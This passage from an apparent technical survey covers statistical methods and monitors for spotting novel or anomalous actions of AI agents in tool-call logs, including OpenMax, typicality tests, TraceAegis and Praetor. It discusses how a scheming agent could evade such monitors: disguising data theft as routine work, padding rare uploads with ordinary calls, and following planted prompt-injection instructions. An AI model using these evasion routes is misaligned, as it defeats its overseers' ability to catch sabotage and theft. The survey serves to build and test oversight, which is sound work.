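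The steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable. An agent that has just opened a file will probably edit it, test it and open it again. If the observer removes one of these calls, similar calls remain next to it, so the removed call looks less new than it was when the agent made it.

Suppose each call an agent makes has a 0.1 chance of concerning a file it has never touched, and otherwise concerns the same file as the previous call. Good–Turing estimates that chance as the fraction of calls whose file appears only once in the log. A file appears only once if the agent leaves it immediately, so the estimate is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a tenth of the correct value, and a longer log doesn't correct the error. *Just Wing It* (2024) analyses a similar "sticky" process, for which the bias also never disappears.

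Nakul and colleagues solve this by leaving out a window made up of the call and a number of calls after it. With a window of 50 calls, the first call on a file almost never has a match left, because the agent has usually moved on by the end of the window. Later calls on the file still match the first one. The estimate is then about 0.099, which is nearly right. Nakul and colleagues also prove that the best achievable squared error grows in proportion to the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its past, so 10,000 dependent calls contain less information than 10,000 independent ones.

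An observer of the coding agent could extend the window to the end of the trajectory. A call would then count as new if its type hasn't appeared earlier in that trajectory or anywhere in the others. Suppose that, besides the 12 types that appear once, another 18 each appear several times but in only one trajectory. The log then contains 30 new calls, and the estimate rises from 0.0012 to 0.0030.

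Whole trajectories are closer to exchangeable than single calls, and counting them can give a value for ε. Suppose someone identifies the goal of each of 100 past runs and finds 2 goals that occurred in only one run each. The chance that the next run has a goal not seen in those 100 is then about 2%. This estimate is based on data, but it is rough, since Chang and colleagues' interval for small counts runs from 0.2% to 7%.

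Upgrading the agent also breaks exchangeability between trajectories. If the owner replaces the language model after trajectory 400, the new model may use search when the old one would have opened folders. The order of the trajectories then matters, because the new behavior appears only after the upgrade. Leaving out windows doesn't help, since Nakul and colleagues assume a stationary process, one whose statistics stay the same over time. An observer who knows when the upgrade happened can start a new count, and one who doesn't may notice a burst of new types. At a rate of 0.0030, 1,000 calls should contain about 3 new types, so 20 would suggest that the agent, its work or its purpose has changed.

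A planted instruction can similarly change the process that generates an agent's actions partway through a run. The Good–Turing estimate covers only how often the logged process produces something new, not how often a different process will take over, so it can't replace a judgment about how likely sabotage or theft is.

### From a closed classifier to OpenMax

For a call that has already happened, the observer needs a method that uses the content of the call and its context. An ordinary classifier can't express "none of these". It computes a score v for each known class and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

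P(class j) = exp(vⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(vᵢ)

The sum runs over the known classes, so their probabilities add up to 1 for any input. As with posteriors over a fixed list of goals, these probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If three classes of behaviour have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 79%. If the trajectory resembles none of them and the scores are −8, −10 and −10, the first still gets 79%.

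Such a classifier can be wrong far more often than its stated error rate. Xie and colleagues consider sets of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. If the labels follow the Dirichlet-process rule with α = 100 and there have been 100 examples so far, the next label is new half the time, so a set of only known labels contains the right one at most 50% of the time. They solve this by adding a "joker" that stands for every unseen label.

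Open-set recognition is the general name for classification with such a residual class. The simplest method rejects an input when its highest softmax probability is low. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, objected that this rejects uncertain inputs, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs look uncertain. Other researchers had produced "fooling" images that looked like nothing to a human but to which networks assigned a class with high confidence. Bendale and Boult's alternative, OpenMax, was the first method to give a deep network an explicit probability for "unknown". It works as follows:

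1. Record the scores that the network computes just before the softmax, one for each class. Together they form the activation vector of an input.
2. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
3. Measure how far each of these examples lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
4. For a new input, use the fitted curve to judge how extreme its distance from each of its top-scoring classes is. Lower the score of a class accordingly, and add the amount removed to the score of an extra class, "unknown".
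5. Apply the softmax to all the scores, including the extra one.

The third step relies on extreme-value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three families of curves, largely regardless of the distribution they came from. The Weibull curve used here gives the probability that the extreme distances of a class stay below d:

W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) ÷ λ)^κ)

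where τ, λ and κ set its location, width and shape. An input beyond almost all of a class's own extremes has a W close to 1.

Suppose a trajectory has scores of 5, 1 and 1 for three known kinds of behaviour. Softmax gives the first kind a probability of 96%. In a simplified version that adjusts only the highest-scoring kind, a W of 0.9 moves 90% of its score, or 4.5, to "unknown". The known kinds then score 0.5, 1 and 1, and "unknown" gets a probability of 93%. If W is 0.1, "unknown" gets less than 2%.

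Steps 2 and 3 use only members of known classes, so W describes how far ordinary members stray from the average, much as a p-value does. It doesn't measure how often unknown behaviours lie equally far out, so the 93% is not a measured frequency. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that an absolute threshold is hard to calibrate because it depends on the "unknown unknowns". They also expected trouble when an unknown class closely resembles a known one. For example, a photograph of an unfamiliar species of shark can produce nearly the same pattern of scores as a photograph of a familiar one.

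In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) fit the Weibull curves directly to the activations, without averages or distances, and report better results than OpenMax. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) trains an extra "dummy" output and shifts its score until the classifier accepts 95% of known validation examples. This needs no unknown data, but it sets only the false-alarm rate and doesn't calibrate the probability that a rejected input is unknown.

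### What open-set methods achieve now

*Open Horizons* (2025) compares four simple scores on images, using networks with fixed weights. The first is the highest softmax probability. The energy score is based on the logarithm of Σ exp(vᵢ), which preserves the overall height of the values vᵢ, while softmax discards it. In the example above, this logarithm is 2.2 for the first trajectory and −7.8 for the second. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from a class average relative to the spread of the class, and the nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training examples. ResNet-50 is an older image network, and CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions.

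| Score | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, CLIP | Known images rejected, ResNet-50 | Known images rejected, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.60 | 0.84 | 87% | 40% |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.87 | 85% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% | 52% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.53 | 0.88 | 92% | 38% |

The last two columns show results at a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of unknown images. At that threshold, even the best combination also rejects more than a third of known images. At that rate, an observer checking 10,000 ordinary actions would get nearly 4,000 false alarms, despite an AUROC of 0.88.

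The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of score. Switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP raised AUROC by 0.23 to 0.40, while the four scores on CLIP were within 0.04 of each other. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) likewise notes, in summarising earlier research, that simple scores remain competitive and that networks with better accuracy on known classes tend to recognise unknown ones better. An observer of agents should probably work on a good representation of trajectories before choosing an elaborate rejection rule. The same paper points out that researchers have tested these methods mainly on images, so the percentages show how hard the problem can be but don't predict results for tool calls.

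### Hiding known classes

The observer can create the missing examples by pretending not to know some of the known ones. Suppose investigators have sorted the logged trajectories into eight kinds of behaviour, such as fixing tests and upgrading libraries. Calibration by held-out classes then works like this:

1. Remove one kind from the training data completely.
2. Train the recogniser on the other seven.
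3. Test it on runs of the hidden kind and on fresh runs of the seven known kinds, and record the probability it gives to the residual class each time.
4. Repeat this with each of the other kinds hidden.
5. Group the test runs by stated probability, and compare each group with the share of its runs that really came from a hidden kind.

If the recogniser gives 200 runs a residual probability of about 60% and 90 of them came from a hidden kind, the observed frequency is 45%. The recogniser is therefore overconfident, and the observer can replace 60% with 45% in future.

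But the 45% depends on how many hidden runs the observer put into the test. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), which concerns actions in video, measures detection on equal numbers of known and unknown examples. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* (2022) hides 4 of 10 classes. In real use, novelty is presumably much rarer. If half the test runs were hidden ones but only 2% of real runs have an unlisted goal, Bayes' rule turns the odds of 45 to 55 into

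(45 ÷ 55) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 0.017

or a probability of about 1.6%. The 2% is the Good–Turing estimate from the 100 investigated runs, so counting supplies the base rate that the hidden classes can't. With the ends of its interval, 0.2% and 7%, the result ranges from about 0.2% to 6%.

The method also assumes that future novelty will resemble the hidden classes, and the evidence for this is not encouraging. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) recognises human activities and hides either dragging something, running, or riding a tram. Detection varied greatly with the hidden activity, and each of the three was the hardest to detect for at least one method. Calibrating on one activity alone would have given misleading estimates for the others.

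Tuning on stand-ins can also backfire. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) tested EVM, a method that fits Weibull curves to distances between classes, with settings chosen using "negative" classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. EVM did far worse than a simple threshold on the highest softmax probability where the real unknowns differed most from the stand-ins. It had no advantage over the threshold even where the unknowns resembled the stand-ins, so poor stand-ins can't fully explain its results.

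Some experiments avoid this difficulty in a way that an observer can't copy. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) treats half the classes in each of three datasets as unknown, then puts a fifth of the examples from those classes in the validation set and the rest in the test set, so both sets contain the same unknown classes. An observer of agents would need results for classes that weren't used to choose the settings.

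In a stricter test, the observer hides two kinds of behaviour from the recogniser, calibrates it with one, and checks its probabilities on the other. If the results differ widely between pairs, their average is a poor guide to the next new behaviour. The number of kinds matters more here than the number of actions. If the eight kinds and the next new one were exchangeable, the new one would have a 1 in 9 chance of being the hardest to detect, even if the log contained millions of actions.

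Behaviours hidden from the recogniser during training probably aren't exchangeable with behaviours nobody has seen. Investigators can only hide behaviours they have already recognised and named, which tend to be the common and distinctive ones. Splitting the log by time is more realistic. The observer trains the recogniser on the first 300 trajectories and tests it on kinds of behaviour that first appeared in the last 100, which were new at that point.

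Calibrating on hidden classes from an ordinary log prepares the recogniser only for new kinds of honest work, not for disguised attacks. Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to miss an image of a hammerhead shark altered to pass for a great white, because the two classes produce such similar scores. An agent that disguises a theft as a software library upgrade would have the same advantage.

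## Rarity, density and typicality

Unlike hiding known kinds of behaviour, density scoring doesn't require someone to sort the log into kinds first. Without using any information about the agent's goals, the observer turns each trajectory into numbers, fits a model of where the logged trajectories are common and where they are sparse, and flags any new trajectory that lands in a sparse region.

In the running example, the simplest numbers are 20 counts, one for each type of tool call. These ignore the order of the calls and their targets. An embedding keeps more information. A language model converts the text of the calls into a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Counts have probabilities, while continuous quantities such as embeddings and waiting times have densities, meaning probability per unit of length or volume. The observer can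 set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary trajectories score above it, which would flag about 20 of the 400 in the log.

### Three common scores

A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump, usually a bell curve, on each logged trajectory and averages the bumps. A new trajectory gets a high density if it is close to many logged ones. If the bumps are very narrow, every new trajectory looks rare, and if they are very wide, none does. With 400 trajectories in 20 dimensions, most of the space is empty, so the estimate depends mainly on the nearest few trajectories.

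An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. By training on the log, it learns regularities, for example that the agent runs the tests about as often as it edits a file. A run with 12 edits and no tests breaks this pattern, so the network reconstructs it poorly. The size of the reconstruction error is the score. This error is not a probability, and a large enough network can also reconstruct inputs that resemble nothing in the log.

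An *isolation forest* picks one of the counts at random, splits the trajectories at a random value between that count's minimum and maximum, and repeats this within each group until every trajectory is alone. Unusual trajectories need few splits. If one run deleted nine branches and no other run deleted more than one, a random split on that count isolates the unusual run eight times out of nine. A trajectory's score is the average number of splits needed to isolate it over many random trees. DEXTER, the detector that detected correlated noise in the control tasks, uses the same principle.

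### Why a stuck agent gets the best likelihood

Suppose an agent reads a file with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps and otherwise does something else. The most probable sequence is 100 reads, which has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰ and so occurs in about 0.003% of runs. Each sequence with 90 reads and 10 other calls is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they make up 13% of all runs.

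An agent that is stuck in a loop and only reads therefore gets the highest possible likelihood, even if the observer's model is exactly right. A p-value doesn't help if "at least as extreme" means "no more probable", because no sequence is more probable than this one, so its p-value is 1.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in images. A bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d from the centre (32 when d is 1,024), where there is far more volume. One image model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave an all-black image the highest density of any input the researchers tried, but they never saw it generate one. Another model, Glow, was trained on photographs of animals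 and vehicles but gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data.

### Typicality

A sequence is typical if its likelihood is close to the likelihood that the model's own samples usually have. Formally, N independent observations are typical if

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε

where H is the entropy, the average score of the model's own samples, and ε is a tolerance. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes that typical sequences are only a small subset of all possible ones, but that a long enough sample is almost certain to be among them.

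In the example, the entropy is 0.325 per call, and a run with k calls other than reads has an average score of 0.105 + 0.022 × k. With ε = 0.15, runs with 4 to 16 other calls are typical, and these make up about 97% of ordinary runs. The stuck agent's run has an average of 0.105, so it is atypical and triggers an alarm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test also rejects sequences that match the predictions too well.

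Entropy has no simple formula for a neural network, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate it from data:

1. Train the model on one part of the normal data and keep another part aside.
2. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training data. This is the estimate of H.
3. Draw many random batches of size M from the data kept aside, and record how far each batch's average is from H.
4. Use a high percentile of these distances, such as the 99th, as the threshold.
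5. Flag a new batch if its average is farther from H than the threshold.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. It also flagged between 1% and 5% of familiar ones.

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
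| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Most of the successes required a batch of at least ten images from the same source. For an observer of agents, a batch might be ten runs from the same account. A single long trajectory partly substitutes for a batch, because each call adds a term to the average.

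With PixelCNN, the typicality test failed to detect the letters because their likelihoods had almost the same distribution as those of new clothing images. A test that compared the images in more detail caught every batch of ten, so the images contained the information needed to detect the letters, but the likelihood lost it. With CIFAR-100, a collection of images similar to CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of batches, even when each contained 150 images.

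### What typicality misses

Nalisnick and colleagues show that, given enough data, their test detects any other process unless that process's typical set lies inside the model's own. A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so the test misses more processes. Anomalous actions are therefore easier to hide in the log of an agent with varied work than in that of an agent that does the same thing every day.

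An agent can also offset improbable calls with probable ones. Suppose that 0.1% of the calls in the example are uploads, an average of one upload in every ten runs. A run with 97 reads and 3 uploads has an average score of 0.31, close to the entropy, which is now 0.33. The run is therefore almost perfectly typical, though fewer than 1 in 6,000 ordinary runs contain that many uploads. Scoring each call separately would reveal the uploads immediately.

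The average also ignores order. If a run contains exactly ten calls other than reads, the chance that all ten are consecutive is about 1 in 190 billion, but the average score is the same wherever they fall. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the typicality test using tests from time series analysis, which look for patterns that a sequence should not contain if the model is right. These tests could detect the ten consecutive calls.

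Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains the failures on images. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider it implausible that the unfamiliar images of interest lie where the true density is high, and attribute the failures to small errors in the fitted models. They may be right about the images of house numbers, since nobody knows the true density of photographs. But model error can't explain the stuck agent, because the model in that example has no error.

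### How a change of units reverses what looks rare

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that better models alone would not make density scores reliable. The argument starts from the principle that whether an event is anomalous should not depend on how it is represented. If one representation can be converted into another and back without loss, both contain the same information. A detector with unlimited data and a perfect model should therefore give the same result for both.

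Densities violate this principle. When an invertible function f changes the representation, the density changes as follows:

density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |f′(x)|

The density falls wherever f stretches the scale and rises wherever f compresses it. (With several dimensions, the divisor is the factor by which f changes a small volume.)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the pauses between an agent's calls last between 0.1 and 1 second, and 70% last between 10 and 100 seconds, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. If the observer records pauses in seconds, a half-second pause has a density of 0.26 and a 50-second pause has a density of 0.006, so the long pause looks 43 times rarer. If the observer records the base-10 logarithm of the pause instead, the densities are 0.3 and 0.7, and the short pause looks rarer. The agent's behaviour and the observer's knowledge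 of it are the same in both cases.

The observer could also replace each pause by its percentile among all pauses. The density is then 1 everywhere, so no pause looks rarer than any other. The typicality test fails too, because every batch has the average score expected under the model. Le Lan and Dinh use a version of this conversion that handles any number of dimensions by converting one coordinate at a time.

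They then prove two stronger results. For practically any ranking of the points, there is an invertible representation that changes only one coordinate and makes the densities follow that ranking. In two or more dimensions, rotating a small region that contains both an ordinary point and an outlier can also swap their densities without changing the overall distribution. Training a network to turn trajectories into a standard bell curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the outliers end up where the curve is low.

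One of their examples uses raw pixel values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about 1 in 1,000 is white, and 1 in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colour values 1,000 times as large as the white pixels' range, so black and white have the same density, and a density score flags only the grey.

Engineers rarely choose a representation to mislead their own detector, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. The theorems rule out a guarantee of detection but don't show that any particular sensible representation will fail. Still, people choose the units, embedding model and log format for reasons other than detection, and each choice affects which runs look rare.

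Flagging low densities amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen representation. An observer who measures pauses in seconds assumes that an anomalous pause is as likely to last between 50 and 51 seconds as between 0 and 1. An observer who uses the logarithm of the pause length assumes that it is as likely to last between 10 and 100 seconds as between 0.1 and 1. Either assumption may be reasonable, but the observer has to justify it from knowledge of how agents go wrong, because records of normal runs contain no evidence about how anomalies are distributed.

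The argument does not apply directly to tool calls, because they are discrete and renaming discrete items doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh point out, however, that the choice of categories has a similar effect. In the running example, that choice is the level of description.

### Likelihood ratios against a background model

The observer can make this assumption explicit by dividing an action's probability under the normal model by its probability under a second model, called the background. A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Plain density scoring is the special case where the background is uniform.

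Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a version of the likelihood ratio for neural networks while trying to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria. The likelihood from a model of known bacteria separated known from unknown with an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of G and C in the sequence, which varies between bacteria from 16.5% to 75%, so an unknown sequence could get a high likelihood just because it had a lot of G and C.

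They treat each input x as a background part, which follows general statistics, and a specific part, which contains the patterns that characterise the normal data. If p is the normal model and p₀ the background model, then

log [p(x) ÷ p₀(x)] ≈ log p(specific part) − log p₀(specific part)

This holds if both models describe the background part equally well, so that it cancels, and if the normal model gives the characteristic patterns a clearly higher probability than the background model does. To get the background model, Ren and colleagues train the same kind of network on copies of the normal data in which they have replaced 10 to 20% of the letters at random. This destroys the characteristic patterns but roughly preserves the general statistics. They report that the ratio did significantly better than the plain likelihood on images and better than existing methods on DNA.

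Choosing the amount of damage requires abnormal examples, but these can be simulated or differ in kind from the ones the detector is meant to find. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) criticizes the extra training and the conditions on the background model, and proposes a score that needs neither.

An observer could corrupt the coding agent's log in the same way, by replacing some calls at random. The effect of frequent file openings on the score would largely cancel, since both models give them high probability, while a habit such as testing after each edit would still affect it. But this background does not help with the stuck agent. If the observer swaps 15% of the calls in the 100-step example between "read" and "something else", the background model gives a read a probability of 0.78. The logarithm of the ratio of normal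 to background probability is then 14.3 for the stuck run and 5.0 for a run with ten other calls, so the stuck agent still gets the best score. An observer who anticipated stuck agents could catch this one by using a background in which 1% of runs consist only of reads, because the stuck run would then be at least 375 times more probable under the background than under the normal model.

The background model has the same role as the catch-all's likelihood, x, in Bayes' rule. Splitting the Good–Turing estimate equally gave the payroll call a probability of 0.00001, and the invented model of agents in general gave it 0.0002. The ratio is 1 to 20, so the call is evidence for "an agent unlike this one", subject to the same reservations as x. The background can also be the log of another group of agents, and the ratio then shows what distinguishes the two groups.

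### When normal data are not enough

Theorists have studied whether any method, whatever its score, could learn to detect abnormal data from normal examples alone. The learner sees only the normal process. It then has to classify a mixture in which a fraction α comes from an abnormal process it has never seen. Its risk is

(1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

Detection is learnable for a class of situations if one method, given enough normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk in each of them.

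Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the normal and abnormal processes can be any pair. The obstacle is overlap, where either process could produce the same observation. Suppose 10% of honest runs upload a file. Whether to flag uploads depends on how often abnormal runs upload files and on how common abnormal runs are. The log contains neither number, and collecting more honest runs won't reveal them. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

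Fang and colleagues show that, for families of rules of limited complexity, the absence of overlap isn't enough either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this to rules of any kind. In one case, the right rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and a learner can't tell from a finite log which number that is. A learner who accepts only the numbers in the log will reject almost every new normal one, and a learner who also accepts the numbers in between may accept the exception. The paper also shows that no learner can get the expected risk below α × (1 − α) in every situation without overlap. If 2% of runs are abnormal (α = 0.02), this limit is 0.0196, while an observer who never raises an alarm has a risk of 0.02.

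For agents, the exception could be a server address that differs by one digit from the company's own. No honest run uses it, but a log of honest runs doesn't distinguish it from a legitimate address the agent hasn't needed yet.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish *uniform* learnability, where the observer can calculate in advance how long a log is sufficient, from *non-uniform* learnability. In the non-uniform case, the method eventually succeeds, but the log length it needs depends on the unknown processes and cannot be bounded in advance. The table translates the main conditions into statements about agent logs. All conditions after the first row also assume no overlap.

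| Condition | What it means for agent logs | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Some runs could come from either process | Not in general |
| No overlap, nothing else known | A forbidden run may differ from an honest one by a single character | Not in general |
| Finitely many possible observations | The observer distinguishes a fixed number of calls or runs | Yes, with a large enough network |
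| A gap of known size | Every abnormal run differs from every honest run by at least a known amount | Non-uniformly; uniformly if honest runs stay within a region of known size |
| A smooth density, with known limits on its steepness | Slightly changing a run only slightly changes how often it occurs | Same as for a gap |
| A convex normal region and a continuous distribution | Any blend of two honest runs is also honest | Non-uniformly only |

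The condition of finitely many observations is easy to satisfy in theory. The running example has 20 types of call, and a long enough log will contain every type that honest agents use. A new type would then be a sure sign of an abnormal process. But an agent can steal files by opening and uploading them, which are types of call that honest agents also use. Describing whole sequences of 25 calls reduces this overlap, but no log will cover all the sequences that honest agents produce.

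If the gap between honest runs and thefts is known, the learner accepts everything within that distance of a logged run. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector works in this case too, if the space of observations is bounded. An observer could look for the gap by staging some thefts and measuring how far they are from the closest honest runs. This would only cover kinds of theft that someone had thought of, and an agent that disguised its actions could close the gap.

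Smoothness gives density scores their most direct support. If the density of honest runs cannot change abruptly, it must fall gradually to zero before the abnormal region begins, so flagging low densities works. The server address example violates this condition if the observer measures distance by the text of the call, because a common call and a forbidden one differ by one digit. A representation that records whether the server belongs to the company would remove the problem, but only because the observer added that knowledge.

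It is doubtful that an agent's normal runs form a convex set. A run with ten payroll lookups and no uploads may be an ordinary salary job, and one with ten uploads and no payroll lookups may be a software release. A run with five of each is exactly halfway between them but could be a leak.

Fang and colleagues also find that detection can succeed when there are only finitely many possible normal processes, such as a known list of agent versions. For each version, there must be a single rule that does nearly as well as possible on both honest runs and every kind of abnormal run. An observer who can't list the abnormal runs can't verify that such a rule exists.

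These theorems describe the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have convenient properties, such as a gap, and are closer to an average case. This seems plausible for photographs, but the behaviour of an agent that has learned to avoid alarms could approach the worst case.

### Density scores on language-model embeddings

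Recent work on text shows how much the representation matters in practice. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) embedded 10,000 harmless instructions as vectors of 1,024 numbers. Their distances from the average vector clustered in a thin shell, as theory predicts for a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers then tried to separate the harmless texts from 2,000 toxic ones by distance alone. Ordinary distance from the average gave an AUROC of 0.733, while the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for spread, gave 0.944. The Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance after an invertible stretching of the space, so the improvement came entirely from the kind of change that Le Lan and Dinh describe.

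The full detector, T3, learned from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. It embeds each text with three language models and computes four statistics about the text's neighbours in each embedding. These include whether the text falls within the usual distance between harmless texts and how many harmless texts lie close to it. T3 then fits a density model or a similar boundary to these 12 numbers. At a threshold that caught 95% of harmful texts, one version wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless texts on a benchmark of offensive language and 3.5% on one of hate speech. The best competing method wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. A single version trained on English performed nearly the same across more than 14 languages.

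These figures are impressive, but the harmful and harmless texts came from different datasets, so some of the separation may reflect differences in style, such as between a social-media post and an instruction to an assistant. A 75% reduction in wrongful refusals on a benchmark made for that problem partly answers this concern. Two of the four statistics also depend on the other texts in the test, so a text's score can change depending on which texts it is tested with.

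Ganguly and colleagues tested prompts and model outputs, not agents' actions. They argue that an attack must deviate from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. An agent with a hidden purpose doesn't have to act unusually, because it can use the same tools in the same way as an honest one. In an embedding, the call that opens the payroll folder may lie close to thousands of other calls that open folders and would then score as typical.

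## Detectors for the tool calls of language-model agents

A call that scores as typical may still come at an unusual point in a sequence. Security researchers used the order of a program's actions to detect break-ins long before language-model agents, and some detectors for agents adapt this method directly.

### Short sequences of system calls

A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, used these calls to describe a program's normal behaviour. A full run of a complex program will probably differ from every earlier run, but they found that the order of neighbouring calls hardly varies.

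Their method slides a window along the record of normal runs. For each call, it stores which calls came one place later, which came two places later, and so on up to k places. It then does the same with a new run and counts the pairs that are missing from the database. A run of L calls contains

k × (L − (k + 1) ÷ 2)

such pairs. In their example, a run has eight calls and k is 3, which makes 18 pairs. If a new run differs from the normal one only in its fourth call, 4 of the 18 pairs are missing from the database, a mismatch of 22%.

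Forrest and colleagues built a database for sendmail, a program that delivers email, from 112 test messages meant to cover as many normal uses as possible. The messages caused more than 1.5 million system calls, which contained only about 1,500 different combinations of two calls and the distance between them. Roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs from other common programs were missing from this database. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program.

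The result depends on what goes into the database. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour by deliberately exercising a program's functions and by recording people's real use. Deliberate exercise covers only the uses someone thought of, while recordings may miss legitimate functions that people rarely need, or include an attack that nobody noticed. Critics later objected that such detectors raise too many false alarms and that attackers can evade them by imitating normal sequences.

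Forrest and colleagues also ignored the parameters of the calls. Without them, the payroll call in the running example would look like any other call that opens a folder, and the method would miss it if the calls around it were ordinary. They expected to have trouble detecting an intruder who logs in with someone else's valid password. An agent that follows a planted instruction is in a similar position, because it already has permission to use its tools.

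A program's code limits the sequences of calls it can make, but a language-model agent has no similar limit and may reorder its calls because a user phrased the request differently. Designers of agent detectors have therefore added information beyond the call sequence, such as the parameters of each call or the text of the task.

### TraceAegis: rules learned from gateway logs

TraceAegis, the system by Liu and colleagues for observers who can't see the prompts, builds a profile of normal behaviour from the gateway's log of tool calls, in three steps:

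1. Assign each tool a level according to where it occurs in normal traces. Tools that can occur in either order, such as the checklists of two clinic departments, get the same level.
2. Split each trace into units with one tool per level. If a patient needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the trace becomes two units, one for each department.
3. Have a language model write a rule for each unit, stating the conditions under which it occurs, and merge the rules for units with the same tools. For example, a knee or arm complaint leads to orthopaedics.

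When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether each unit has occurred before. If so, a language model compares the unit's conditions with those in the rule. One similar item in each set of conditions is enough for a match, and extra items are ignored. This presumably prevents some false alarms, but it could let through an unusual addition to an ordinary request.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchase requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half followed a familiar order but made a wrong connection, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

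With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic traces. DeepSeek-V3 caught 233 without the profile. Liu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other figures imply about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 (about 10 of 300 normal traces) and about 36% with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model.

Splitting the traces into units was especially important. Without it, the F1 score with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the rules mixed up the conditions for different departments. Without the rules about conditions, the score fell only to 0.908.

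Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before it finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with an altered path. This is a recall of 94.3%, which they call accuracy. They give no false-alarm rate for this test.

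TraceAegis can detect the wrong referrals only because the clinic's log includes the patient's complaint. It would probably do much worse on a log that lacks the reason for a call, as in the payroll case.

### A firewall that permits only familiar sequences

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds more directly on the work of Forrest and colleagues. It presents Praetor, a firewall that blocks unfamiliar tool calls before they run. Praetor compiles harmless runs into a finite automaton, a map of states and the permitted steps between them. Each state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it. Suppose a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If a planted instruction makes it send an email immediately after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call because the map contains no such step.

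Each permitted step also has limits on its parameters. A number must lie within the range observed at that step, widened by 5% at each end. A text's embedding must be close enough to the average embedding of earlier texts. Values from a fixed set, and sensitive parameters such as file paths, must match an earlier value exactly.

Praetor would therefore block the payroll call, but it would also block any call on a file created since someone last updated the map. In the invented counts used for the Good–Turing estimate, 15% of calls had a new combination of type and exact target. At that rate, Praetor would stop the coding agent almost four times in an average run of 25 calls. It also drops states with fewer than three observed onward steps. If the three branch deletions in the log each followed a different series of calls, Praetor would drop all three and block every later deletion.

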